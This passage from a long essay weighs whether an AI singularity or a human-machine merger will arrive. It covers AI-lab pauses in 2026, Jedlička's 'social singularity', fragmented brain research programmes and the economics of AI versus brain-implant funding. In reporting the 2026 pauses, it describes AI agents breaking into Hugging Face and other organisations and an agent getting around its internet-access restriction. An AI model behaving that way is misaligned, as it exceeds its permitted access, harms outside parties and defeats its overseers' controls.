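This reasoning fails if a lead of a few months decides the race permanently, because the rival has no chance to respond. People who expect AI systems to improve themselves very quickly think such a lead could be decisive, so they need verification that works in days or weeks. Developers would also have to agree on what to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity in November 2026, proposed it as a measure of pace and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score means a better model.

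A small number of suppliers would make a pause easier to enforce. If both developers buy their chips from the same one or two firms, a government can monitor those sales and cut off a developer that breaks the agreement. If a developer with *c* at 0.5 expects to lose another 0.6 from being cut off, its expected loss from continuing is 1.1, and it should pause. Having few suppliers also limits the number of developers. If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two developers and about 12 per cent with twenty.

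Competitors who privately agree to slow down may break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to this problem for lawyers. The companies would avoid most of this risk if a government ordered the same slowdown by law.

### Jedlička's "social singularity"

The payoffs in the game are fixed, but people who dislike where a technology is heading can change the real ones. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, builds a theory on this in an August 2026 paper. He separates the technological singularity from what he calls a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect the technological one. They act as though the threshold were already near or inevitable, and their actions redirect the technology. He counts a reaction as a social singularity only if it becomes strong enough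 to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, which excludes ordinary protest and regulatory delay.

Jedlička argues that the way people interpret events can affect what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. A forecast of a singularity can instead defeat itself, because people who believe the forecast may organise to stop the singularity.

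He thinks such beliefs could lead to action. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to AI. He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. Personal feelings could widen the split, since some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it.

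Institutions also matter in his account. Early decisions can be very hard to reverse, as when the British Parliament settled a long conflict over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States because their laws and economies differ so much.

Jedlička uses these mechanisms to criticise two accounts of how humanity might slowly lose control to AI. Kasirzadeh (2025) describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that build on one another until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles. Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would notice what was happening and resist,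 and that some of their resistance would slow the process.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that resistance works only while someone needs the people who resist. Nineteenth-century workers could put pressure on employers by striking, and on governments because they were needed as soldiers. If AI systems do the work and the policing, a strike would not hurt the owners. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a revolt. He has to show that people would act before they lost their leverage, and he expects many of his mechanisms to start before AI is widely used. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, which he admits is very hard to predict.

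Jedlička's historical examples show people changing the form of a technology or fighting over its effects, but not stopping it. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Mechanisation went ahead. Parliament chose a track width, and the railways spread. Jedlička says that a social singularity might prevent the technological one, or that people might ignore the warnings and reach it anyway. He also allows that anticipation can speed up development, and investors who expect a singularity do have a reason to fund it.

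### The pauses of 2026

By 2026 many of the people building AI expected it to automate AI research soon, and some of them wanted a way to slow that down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter from employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported its launch on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,171 later. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the problem in the game. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter is not binding.

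For about two and a half years, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this self-imposed pledge in February 2026 because of competitive pressure. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Accidents prompted AI companies to act faster. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our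 alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In September one of OpenAI's agents got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training and using its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By 26 November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes, so its releases were interrupted for about two months at most. In terms of the game, each accident seems to have raised the company's estimate of *c* for a few weeks. All these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them.

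The US government did not add binding limits of its own. In September President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Three days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Some members of Congress want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, though no ban has been enacted so far. The vehement debate that Fuerth predicted has begun, but it is about AI systems rather than people uploading themselves.

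Anthropic went further on its own in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve future ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no accident caused the delay, and smaller research projects continued. The delay therefore fits Jedlička's theory, which predicts that people will slow down because of what they expect to happen, better than the summer's pauses do, although a six-week delay at one company is far from a break in social life.

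It also tests the game's payoffs, in which a developer that pauses alone does worst. Anthropic's competitors did not stop, yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not panic. They may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that new laws would hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

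Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still accepts much of the argument from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading AI company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence on safety doesn't justify this acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

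Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successors. However quickly the machines worked, a 90-day wait would limit the intelligence explosion that Good described to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last, so it would slow a singularity by the machine route without ruling one out.

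A law in one country works only for as long as that country stays ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not wait, two to four 90-day waits would use up that lead. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that a domestic slowdown is far too short, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

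## Fragmented research agendas

Even without a ban, the merger won't happen if researchers never manage to put its parts together. For Kurzweil's version, neuroscientists must learn what the brain's signals mean, and materials scientists must make devices that last for decades in living tissue. Surgeons need a safe way to implant those devices, engineers need computers small and cool enough to sit inside a head, and someone must invent the nanobots. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) likewise summarises the forecast as relying on AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields.

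Some critics argue that people will not merge with machines because science is too fragmented, with researchers building their careers in separate fields. A neuroscientist may win tenure for explaining how a mouse remembers a maze, and a materials scientist for a new polymer. They apply to different funders, publish in different journals and gain little by making their results fit together. No person or agency is responsible for the whole project, so the critics conclude that the technologies it needs will not arrive together.

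The technologies needed for a merger don't have to mature at the same time, though, because the early ones can be combined with the others later. A smartphone combines a touchscreen, a lithium-ion battery, a radio and a satellite-positioning receiver, which engineers developed over several decades for unrelated purposes. Phone makers put them together once the last was good enough. A merger could happen the same way, and its date would then depend on whichever technology was ready last.

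But each part of the smartphone had its own customers before smartphones existed. Sony sold lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in the early 1990s, and the US military paid for the positioning satellites. Some parts of the merger have customers too, since almost everyone buys computers and some paralysed patients need electrodes. It is much harder to think of an early customer for a nanobot that exchanges signals with neurons, so that part could easily be missing when the others are ready.

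### Five parts and many teams

Suppose the merger needs five parts and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready by a certain date. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If they are fully correlated, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 70 per cent.

The real figure would probably fall between these two, because some advances help every field at once. For example, AI might have an even chance of becoming an excellent research tool, and each part might have a 95 per cent chance of success with it and a 45 per cent chance without it. Each part would still have a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five succeeding would be (0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵)/2, or about 40 per cent. Kurzweil in effect assumes a high correlation, since he thinks medicine and nanotechnology are becoming information technologies and will speed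 up along with computing.

The chance of having every part also grows with time. If each of five independent parts is 95 per cent likely to be ready twenty years later, the chance of having all five rises from 17 to 77 per cent. A long list of required parts is therefore a good reason to doubt an early date for the merger, but a much weaker reason to think it will never happen.

Dispersed effort can even improve the odds. If three independent teams work on the same part and each has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The effect on all five parts is much larger:

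| Teams working on each part | Chance for one part | Chance for all five parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 66% | 12% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% |

These gains depend on the teams trying different things. If a coordinator makes all ten follow one plan, they may all fail for the same reason. But if ten teams work on each of four parts and nobody works on the fifth, the chance of a merger is zero. A coordinator could find the neglected part and pay someone to work on it. Governments have made at least three large attempts to organise research relevant to the merger.

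### The 2002 plan for converging technologies

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which probably came closer to a government plan for the merger than anything before or since. The report called for combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (often shortened to NBIC). It discussed treatments for disability, military uses and ways of communicating thoughts that could sometimes replace speech. One passage predicted that within half a century intelligent machines might produce enough wealth to feed, clothe and house everyone.

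The plan had no budget of its own. Its advocates intended to ask the Bush administration for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to The New York Times' *Convergent Technologies*, but no NBIC programme on that scale followed. Roco and Bainbridge's *Progressive Convergence* lists a series of workshops and publications instead.

Mihail Roco also headed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had far more money than the effort to combine nanotechnology with the other three fields. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), the US government put about $20.9 billion into the initiative between 2001 and 2015, or roughly $1.4 billion a year. The effort to combine the four fields mostly produced conferences and books.

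The nanotechnology money did bring some scientists together. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* counts nearly 100 interdisciplinary centres, in subjects from cancer medicine to molecular electronics, and quotes a historian who credits the initiative with closer cooperation among government agencies. But these centres had many different goals, and none of them has built a nanobot that works in the brain. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early review of the initiative, gives one likely reason: the usual way of funding proposals "tends to favor evolutionary ideas and readily achieved research goals". This puts brain nanobots at a disadvantage, because they are neither an evolutionary idea nor a readily achieved goal.

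The idea of convergence spread abroad. By 2008, according to Nanowerk (2008), Germany was funding projects specifically on convergence, and Canada and Spain were working on national strategies. The European Union had become the most active funder of convergence research outside the natural sciences. *Convergence Science to Transform Biomedicine* reports that Iran's Academy of Medical Sciences later set up an NBIC working group.

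As the word "convergence" spread, it lost most of its connection with merging people and machines. Researchers now use it for almost any deep collaboration between disciplines on a large problem, whether in medicine or environmental policy. *Applying theory to practice in a large research center*, a paper from December 2025, cites a review which found that convergence research is still inconsistent in both theory and application.

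### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose a single ambitious goal when it backed the Human Brain Project. The neuroscientist Henry Markram planned to simulate a human brain on a computer, with tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported a commitment of €1.19 billion over ten years and 113 partner organisations. Implant designers could have learned a great deal that they need to know from a working model of the brain, although the simulation itself would not have merged anyone with a machine.

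Many neuroscientists opposed the project, though it needed their work. Its three-person executive committee had decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study how the brain produces thought and behaviour. On 7 July 2014, a group of 154 researchers sent the Commission an open letter of protest, which had more than 500 signatures three days later. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) quotes the letter's judgement that this was "not a well-conceived or implemented project". The signatories also complained that the project's leaders made decisions behind closed doors.

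The protesters had leverage because the project relied on "partnering projects" to raise about half of its funding, and the signatories promised not to take part in them. Genetic Literacy Project's *European brain initiative mired in too much IT* (2014) reprints a warning that this boycott could leave the planned databases empty. Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission at first defended the project's right to choose its own research, though it agreed to examine the management.

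The critics largely won. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (Theil, 2015) reports that a committee of 27 scientists reviewed the dispute and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. The project's board voted in February 2015 to disband the executive committee, and the mediators recommended bringing back the neglected kinds of neuroscience (*Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, Physics Today, 2015). The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, roughly half the sum announced. It produced an online platform with brain atlases, data and simulation software, but it did not simulate a whole human brain.

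This history partly supports the merger's critics, because scientists have their own goals and a funder with a billion euros could not simply assign them a different one. But the Human Brain Project did not fail for lack of a coordinator. Its opponents argued that neuroscientists needed more basic research before they could usefully model the brain. If they were right, the project lacked knowledge that better organisation would not have supplied. Scientists are sensible to try many approaches when nobody knows which will work.

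### The BRAIN Initiative

The American BRAIN Initiative, which President Barack Obama announced in 2013, spread its money over many teams and did not ask them all to contribute to one model. Its planners wanted new tools for mapping brain cells and for recording and changing the activity of brain circuits. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Zach Mainen, a neuroscientist who signed the European protest letter, contrasted this programme with the European one, which he described as a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

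Most of the initiative's public money comes through the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Its BRAIN budget grew from about $46 million in fiscal 2014 to $680 million in 2023, then fell to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. It totaled more than $4 billion over those twelve years. Much of the rise and fall reflects a special fund that Congress created in 2016. Congress set aside $195 million for fiscal 2026, the fund's last year, so from 2027 the initiative depends on what Congress grants it each year.

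The money has produced useful tools and some striking results. The initiative helped pay for a 2021 study in which a paralysed man typed 90 characters a minute by imagining he was writing by hand. It also supported a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024. A similar map of a human brain is still a long way off, because a person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times the fly's 140,000.

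Someone who wants to merge humans with machines can use these tools, although the initiative's funders paid for them without that aim. The initiative's record suggests that a shared set of tools is easier to organise than a shared goal. It also shows how much such a programme depends on its funder, since the budget fell by more than half in two years while the science was going well.

### The complexity brake

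Coordination might be lacking because each field becomes harder to master as scientists learn more. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* in October 2011. They accept that a singularity might happen one day but think it "will be a very long time coming". Faster computers are not enough, they write, because someone must also write the software for a superhuman mind, which requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

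Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expect understanding of the brain to come slowly because of what they call the "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, and some force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves therefore do not expect progress in brain science to speed up as it did in computer chips.

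There is good evidence that specialised knowledge is a growing burden. In a 2009 study of US patents, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were making their first invention later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in teams more often. He had already found, with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Larger teams let narrow specialists combine what they know, so their growth is also evidence that scientists are coping with the burden. But each team has to find the right people, pay them and get them to understand one another.

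Computer chips became harder to improve. Riley Harris, summarizing the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies increased their research effort about eighteen-fold, which amounts to doubling it roughly every ten years. Companies could afford this because they sold chips to almost everyone. Brain implants have had no such market, so a similar fall in research productivity could slow their progress much more.

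Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book. On the organisation of research, he compared individual projects to the particles of a gas. Physicists cannot predict the path of a single particle, but they can predict the temperature and pressure of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that each research project is likewise unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of information technology follow a smooth curve. When one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers come under pressure to find the next.

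Kurzweil's gas comparison is a strong reply for computing. If one company's new chip fails, customers can buy another company's, so one project's success makes up for another's failure and the average is what matters. The merger is different if it needs every one of its parts. If four fields doubled their performance every year and the fifth made no progress, the average would look excellent, but nobody could build the product. The comparison therefore answers the worry about fragmentation only if progress in one field can make up for a lack of it in another.

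He also denied that the brain is as complicated as Allen claimed. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the design takes up 50 million bytes, each bit has to account for about 250,000 connections, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. Researchers who understood these patterns would not have to study every circuit separately.

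This may help someone build an artificial mind on similar principles, but it helps less with an implant, which has to work with the connections in one adult's brain. Experience has shaped many of those connections, and Kurzweil acknowledged that learning adds a significant amount of information to the genome's design.

The blogger Al Fin, who printed extracts from both sides in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), thought Kurzweil was reasoning that because people have solved hard problems before, they will solve all the hard problems to come. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* criticized Allen's case instead. Allen described progress as slow and the distance as long, but without comparable measures of the two, nobody can work out whether researchers will arrive by 2045. The chip figures are one such measure, and they partly support both sides. The curve continued, as Kurzweil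 said it would, but at a rising cost, as the complexity brake would imply.

### AI research came together by itself

Allen and Greaves were most clearly wrong about machines. Cannon (2011) objected at the time, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but AI researchers went on to build very capable systems without scanning a brain or explaining human thought. They trained large neural networks, programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until they perform a task well, and they still only partly understand how these networks work.

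AI research had been fragmented too. In the early 2000s, people who worked on images, speech and translation used different methods and went to different conferences. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design they first tested on translation. Within a few years, other researchers were using it to process text, images and speech and to predict the structure of proteins.

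AI researchers switched to neural networks without any government agency planning it, because the new methods scored better on public tests and published designs could be copied in a few weeks. They trained their networks on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Some researchers still think large neural networks are the wrong path, but the largest developers now build on broadly the same methods, so an improvement in one area often helps in the others.

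AI systems now do part of the research at companies such as Anthropic. This could ease the burden of specialised knowledge, because one model can draw on the literature of more fields than any one person has time to read. It could also help a small team do work that once required several kinds of specialist.

Thorstad thinks machines could still run into bottlenecks, because AI progress depends on several inputs, including computing power and storage, and any one of them could hold back the rest. A commenter on Harris's summary replied that these inputs can partly replace one another. Developers short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use more computing power to generate it. To the extent that this is true, the five-part calculation does not apply to the machine route, because a weakness in one part does not stop the whole. Substitution has limits, since no method can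 train a large model without chips, but AI developers clearly have a good deal of room for it.

Implant designers can also sometimes make up for a failure in one part of a device by changing another, especially when one company employs all the specialists. In 2024 many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks of the operation. Without operating again, the company changed the software that interprets the signals, and he regained control of the cursor and later exceeded his earlier speed. This was possible only because some threads still worked, since software cannot recover signals from neurons that the device no longer reaches.

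AI can also speed up research on merging humans with machines, but much of that research has to be done in living bodies. A ten-year project to develop a new implant might involve four years of design, programming and analysis, followed by six years of animal studies and clinical trials. If AI made the first four years of that work ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 years. An AI developer, by contrast, can often test a new training method in days or weeks and discard it if it fails.

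Companies could shorten the gap between implants by starting work on the next one before trials of the last had ended, and they could improve the software in implants people already had. Without either, each new implant would have to be about 84 times as powerful as the one before to match the yearly doubling that Kurzweil forecast.

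## What companies pay for

Companies pay for much of the research on AI and brain implants, and they hope to earn that money back. Some critics think the need to make a profit will keep companies away from a singularity. Their argument is short:

1. Companies develop things they expect to sell.
2. Nobody can sell a singularity.
3. So companies will build useful products and stop short of a singularity.

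The first two steps are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because companies often cause changes they never set out to sell. Car makers sold cars, for example, which also led to suburbs and traffic jams. The critics must also assume that the products people do buy will not together produce a singularity.

### Sterling and Stross

In a 2004 talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling compared the singularity to an idea from the dot-com bubble and said it had "no business model". He repeated the phrase in a short essay for the website Edge (2013), which had asked contributors what people should worry about, and added that "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking one". Kurzweil had just taken an engineering job at Google, which Sterling called "a firmly commercial enterprise" that would never finance a cataclysm.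 Sterling expected people to get the glut of technical riches that Vinge had described as the alternative to a singularity.

Charles Stross, another novelist, argued in 2011 that customers would not want the machines that a singularity needs. In his essay, reposted on CodeProject as *Three arguments against the singularity*, he assumes that building superhuman AI first requires building AI equivalent to a human. Human intelligence evolved to keep a human body alive, so it comes with sleep, laziness, unstable emotions and motives of its own. Stross doesn't want his self-driving car to argue with him about where to go, and anyone who spends a lot of money on a machine will want work from it and leave such traits out.

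Stross also thinks ethics might get in the way. If a program is conscious, switching it off could be murder, and governments might restrict research on such programs as they restrict research on human embryos. He therefore expects machines with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He admits he can't prove there will be no singularity and says he is only guessing at the odds.

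In *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that designers will try to make AI helpful and free of human failings. But he argued that knowing how AI differs from people is little help in predicting when it will arrive, how fast it will improve or how fast the economy will then grow.

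Hanson's reply is right about the machine route. Good's explosion doesn't require machines that want to design better machines. If an engineer tells an obedient program to design a better one, and then gives the new program the same instruction, the engineer's motives keep the loop going. Stross's argument works only if nobody gives that instruction. One of his readers objected that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own motives tomorrow.

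Stross may also be too confident that companies get only what they order. OpenAI's customers didn't ask for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that designers can fail to leave out behaviour that nobody would pay for, though it doesn't show that the agents had wills of their own.

Sterling's critics thought he had misjudged the market. Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, argued that superhuman AI would grow out of specialised, useful systems rather than an attempt to build a self-aware machine. He cited an AI researcher's estimate that moving from keyword search to real question-answering would be worth about a trillion dollars. He also quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who thought AI might fail because it was technically impossible, but not because "nobody sees any way to make money out of it".

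### $725 billion

Drum and Dvorsky were right about the money. Four technology companies planned to spend a total of $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet, which owns Google, also raised its plan, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*.

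This money pays for ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI, and the companies don't publish a common figure for AI's share. An 80 per cent share would be $580 billion, and half would be about $360 billion. At the lower figure, the four companies spend about as much on AI every four days as the BRAIN Initiative received in twelve years.

Most customers for these data centres want code, answers to questions or better advertising. But frontier developers also want AI that does AI research, the step Good's intelligence explosion depends on. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system is clearly commercially useful even if it is never sold, because a developer that uses it can release better products sooner.

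A company can want automated research without wanting an intelligence explosion, and some of the same companies have asked for ways to slow the research down. Still, Sterling's claim that no powerful group had an interest in work that could lead to a singularity is no longer true.

Sterling's better argument is that the boom might not pay for itself. *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023*, a forum post about his later views, says he expects a hangover rather than a singularity. The sums make this a reasonable worry. Suppose the companies spend $360 billion a year on AI equipment that lasts five years. By the fifth year, they are losing $360 billion worth of equipment annually to wear and obsolescence, so they need at least that much annual income from AI to cover the equipment, plus more for electricity and staff. If sales fall short, they will have to cut back.

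A crash would probably delay a singularity, not prevent it. Many telecommunications companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and later internet companies used the cable cheaply. AI chips would be less useful after a crash because they go out of date much faster than cables, but trained models and published methods would still exist if the companies that paid for them failed.

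### Can useful tools add up to something nobody ordered?

A programmer might buy a tool that completes her lines of code, then a year later one that writes whole functions, and then an agent that does an afternoon's work by itself. Each purchase makes sense on its own, and she never has to decide whether she wants a singularity. If her employer develops AI, the tools also speed up development of the next generation of tools.

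Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, takes this idea much further. He is an ecologist, and he treats competition between companies as a kind of natural selection. Companies that keep more of their earnings can grow faster, so over time they come to dominate the economy. For all companies together, he writes retained earnings as

RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g.

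Here F is what companies produce from natural resources R, labour L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines. Companies pay wages w, returns i to the households that own the capital, and net taxes g. Capital also wears out at rate δ. Whatever output remains is available for growth.

If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the first will be about four times as large after thirty years. If machines make better decisions than managers, companies that hand decisions to machines will grow faster. The formula also implies that selection favours companies that pay their owners less. Pueyo concludes that superintelligence could eventually work against even the rich people who financed it, although nobody programmed it to do so.

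Pueyo calls this a thought experiment, and its assumptions are extreme. It starts with superintelligence already in place and almost no political limits on markets, so it can't show that companies will get that far. It also gives little weight to governments, which sometimes restrain profitable businesses. But it is still a reply to the claim that an outcome needs someone who wants it, because each company in the scenario has a reason to take the next step even though nobody wants the result.

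### Investment in brain-computer interfaces

The case against the merger route is stronger, because far less money goes into it. The totals vary with the companies counted. PitchBook, a financial data firm, found that brain-computer interface (BCI) companies had raised more than $1 billion in 2026 by September, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined. The Financial Times reported these figures in an article summarised in Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*. Science Corporation, an American retinal implant maker, raised another $400 million in November, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026). That puts the 2026 total above $1.4 billion.

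BCI companies probably raised between $650 million and $1.4 billion in 2025. Neuralink alone raised the lower amount in June, according to MedTech Dive, and Crunchbase News expected neuroscience start-ups of all kinds to raise the higher amount that year. The total for both years is roughly $2 billion to $3 billion. Neurotech Reports' *Funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes* gives a similar figure of $2.06 billion over two years, four-fifths of which went to five companies.

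Private investment in AI companies is the fairest comparison. It came to $116.1 billion in the first half of 2025, according to CB Insights figures on freewritings.law. Capital spending buys buildings and chips instead of shares in start-ups, but it gives a better idea of the total effort.

| Comparison | AI | BCI | AI dollars per BCI dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 (AI: first half only) | $116 billion | at most about $1.4 billion | at least 80 |
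| Capital spending against BCI investment, 2026, if half is for AI | $360 billion | about $1.4 billion | about 260 |
| The same, if all of it is for AI | $725 billion | about $1.4 billion | about 520 |

These ratios reflect where investors expect to make money. Nobody knows what a merger would cost, so the ratios can't show that the merger route is underfunded. BCI investment is growing quickly, and in 2026 it was more than three times the yearly average of the previous four years. Some AI spending also helps implants, since better software can get more information from the same electrodes.

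A more serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast is that investors are funding BCIs as medical treatments. Alexander reports in *Investors bet on transformative BCI tech for neuro disorders* that investors hope to treat millions of people with neurological disorders, in a US market that could reach $400 billion. Powell and Zhou (2026) cite a much lower estimate in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, just over $6 billion by 2030.

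### Why implants treat disease first

Regulators and insurers give companies a reason to start by treating disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and patients with severe disabilities have the most to gain from brain surgery. To justify the same operation for healthy people, a company would have to prove a large improvement in an ability such as memory or concentration, and no available implant provides one.

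Companies can get an implant approved more easily if it treats a rare disease, but there is no similar shortcut for one that improves a healthy brain. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. The FDA approved it in 2013 under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, which is meant for small groups of patients. Powell and Zhou explain that the company had to show the device was safe and probably beneficial but avoided the usual large trials, which saved it millions of dollars.

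Insurance coverage has a similar effect. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, agreed to cover $150,000 for the Argus II. Surgery and rehabilitation cost about another $350,000. Insurers pay these costs to treat illness or injury, so a healthy buyer would have to pay the full $500,000 or so herself. At that price, a company would have very few customers.

Companies could still sell brain implants to healthy people later, once surgeons had years of experience implanting them in patients. Botox began as a treatment for eye-muscle disorders, and the FDA approved it for frown lines thirteen years later. The agency has also approved breast implants for healthy women, who pay for the surgery themselves. But neither product requires brain surgery, so regulators would probably ask for much stronger evidence before approving a brain implant for enhancement.

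### Companies that want to enhance people

A few companies say openly that they want to do more than treat disease. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, aims to combine biological and artificial intelligence to improve human capabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company raised $252 million in its first round in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. If PitchBook's count includes that round, the round made up as much as a quarter of the BCI money raised by September. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, which might avoid some of the surgery that puts healthy people off.

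So Sterling's claim that nobody who matters wants a singularity doesn't hold for the merger route either. The head of a leading AI company has helped found a business with almost exactly the aim Kurzweil described. But it has no product, and its $252 million is little compared with the cost of a long medical programme.

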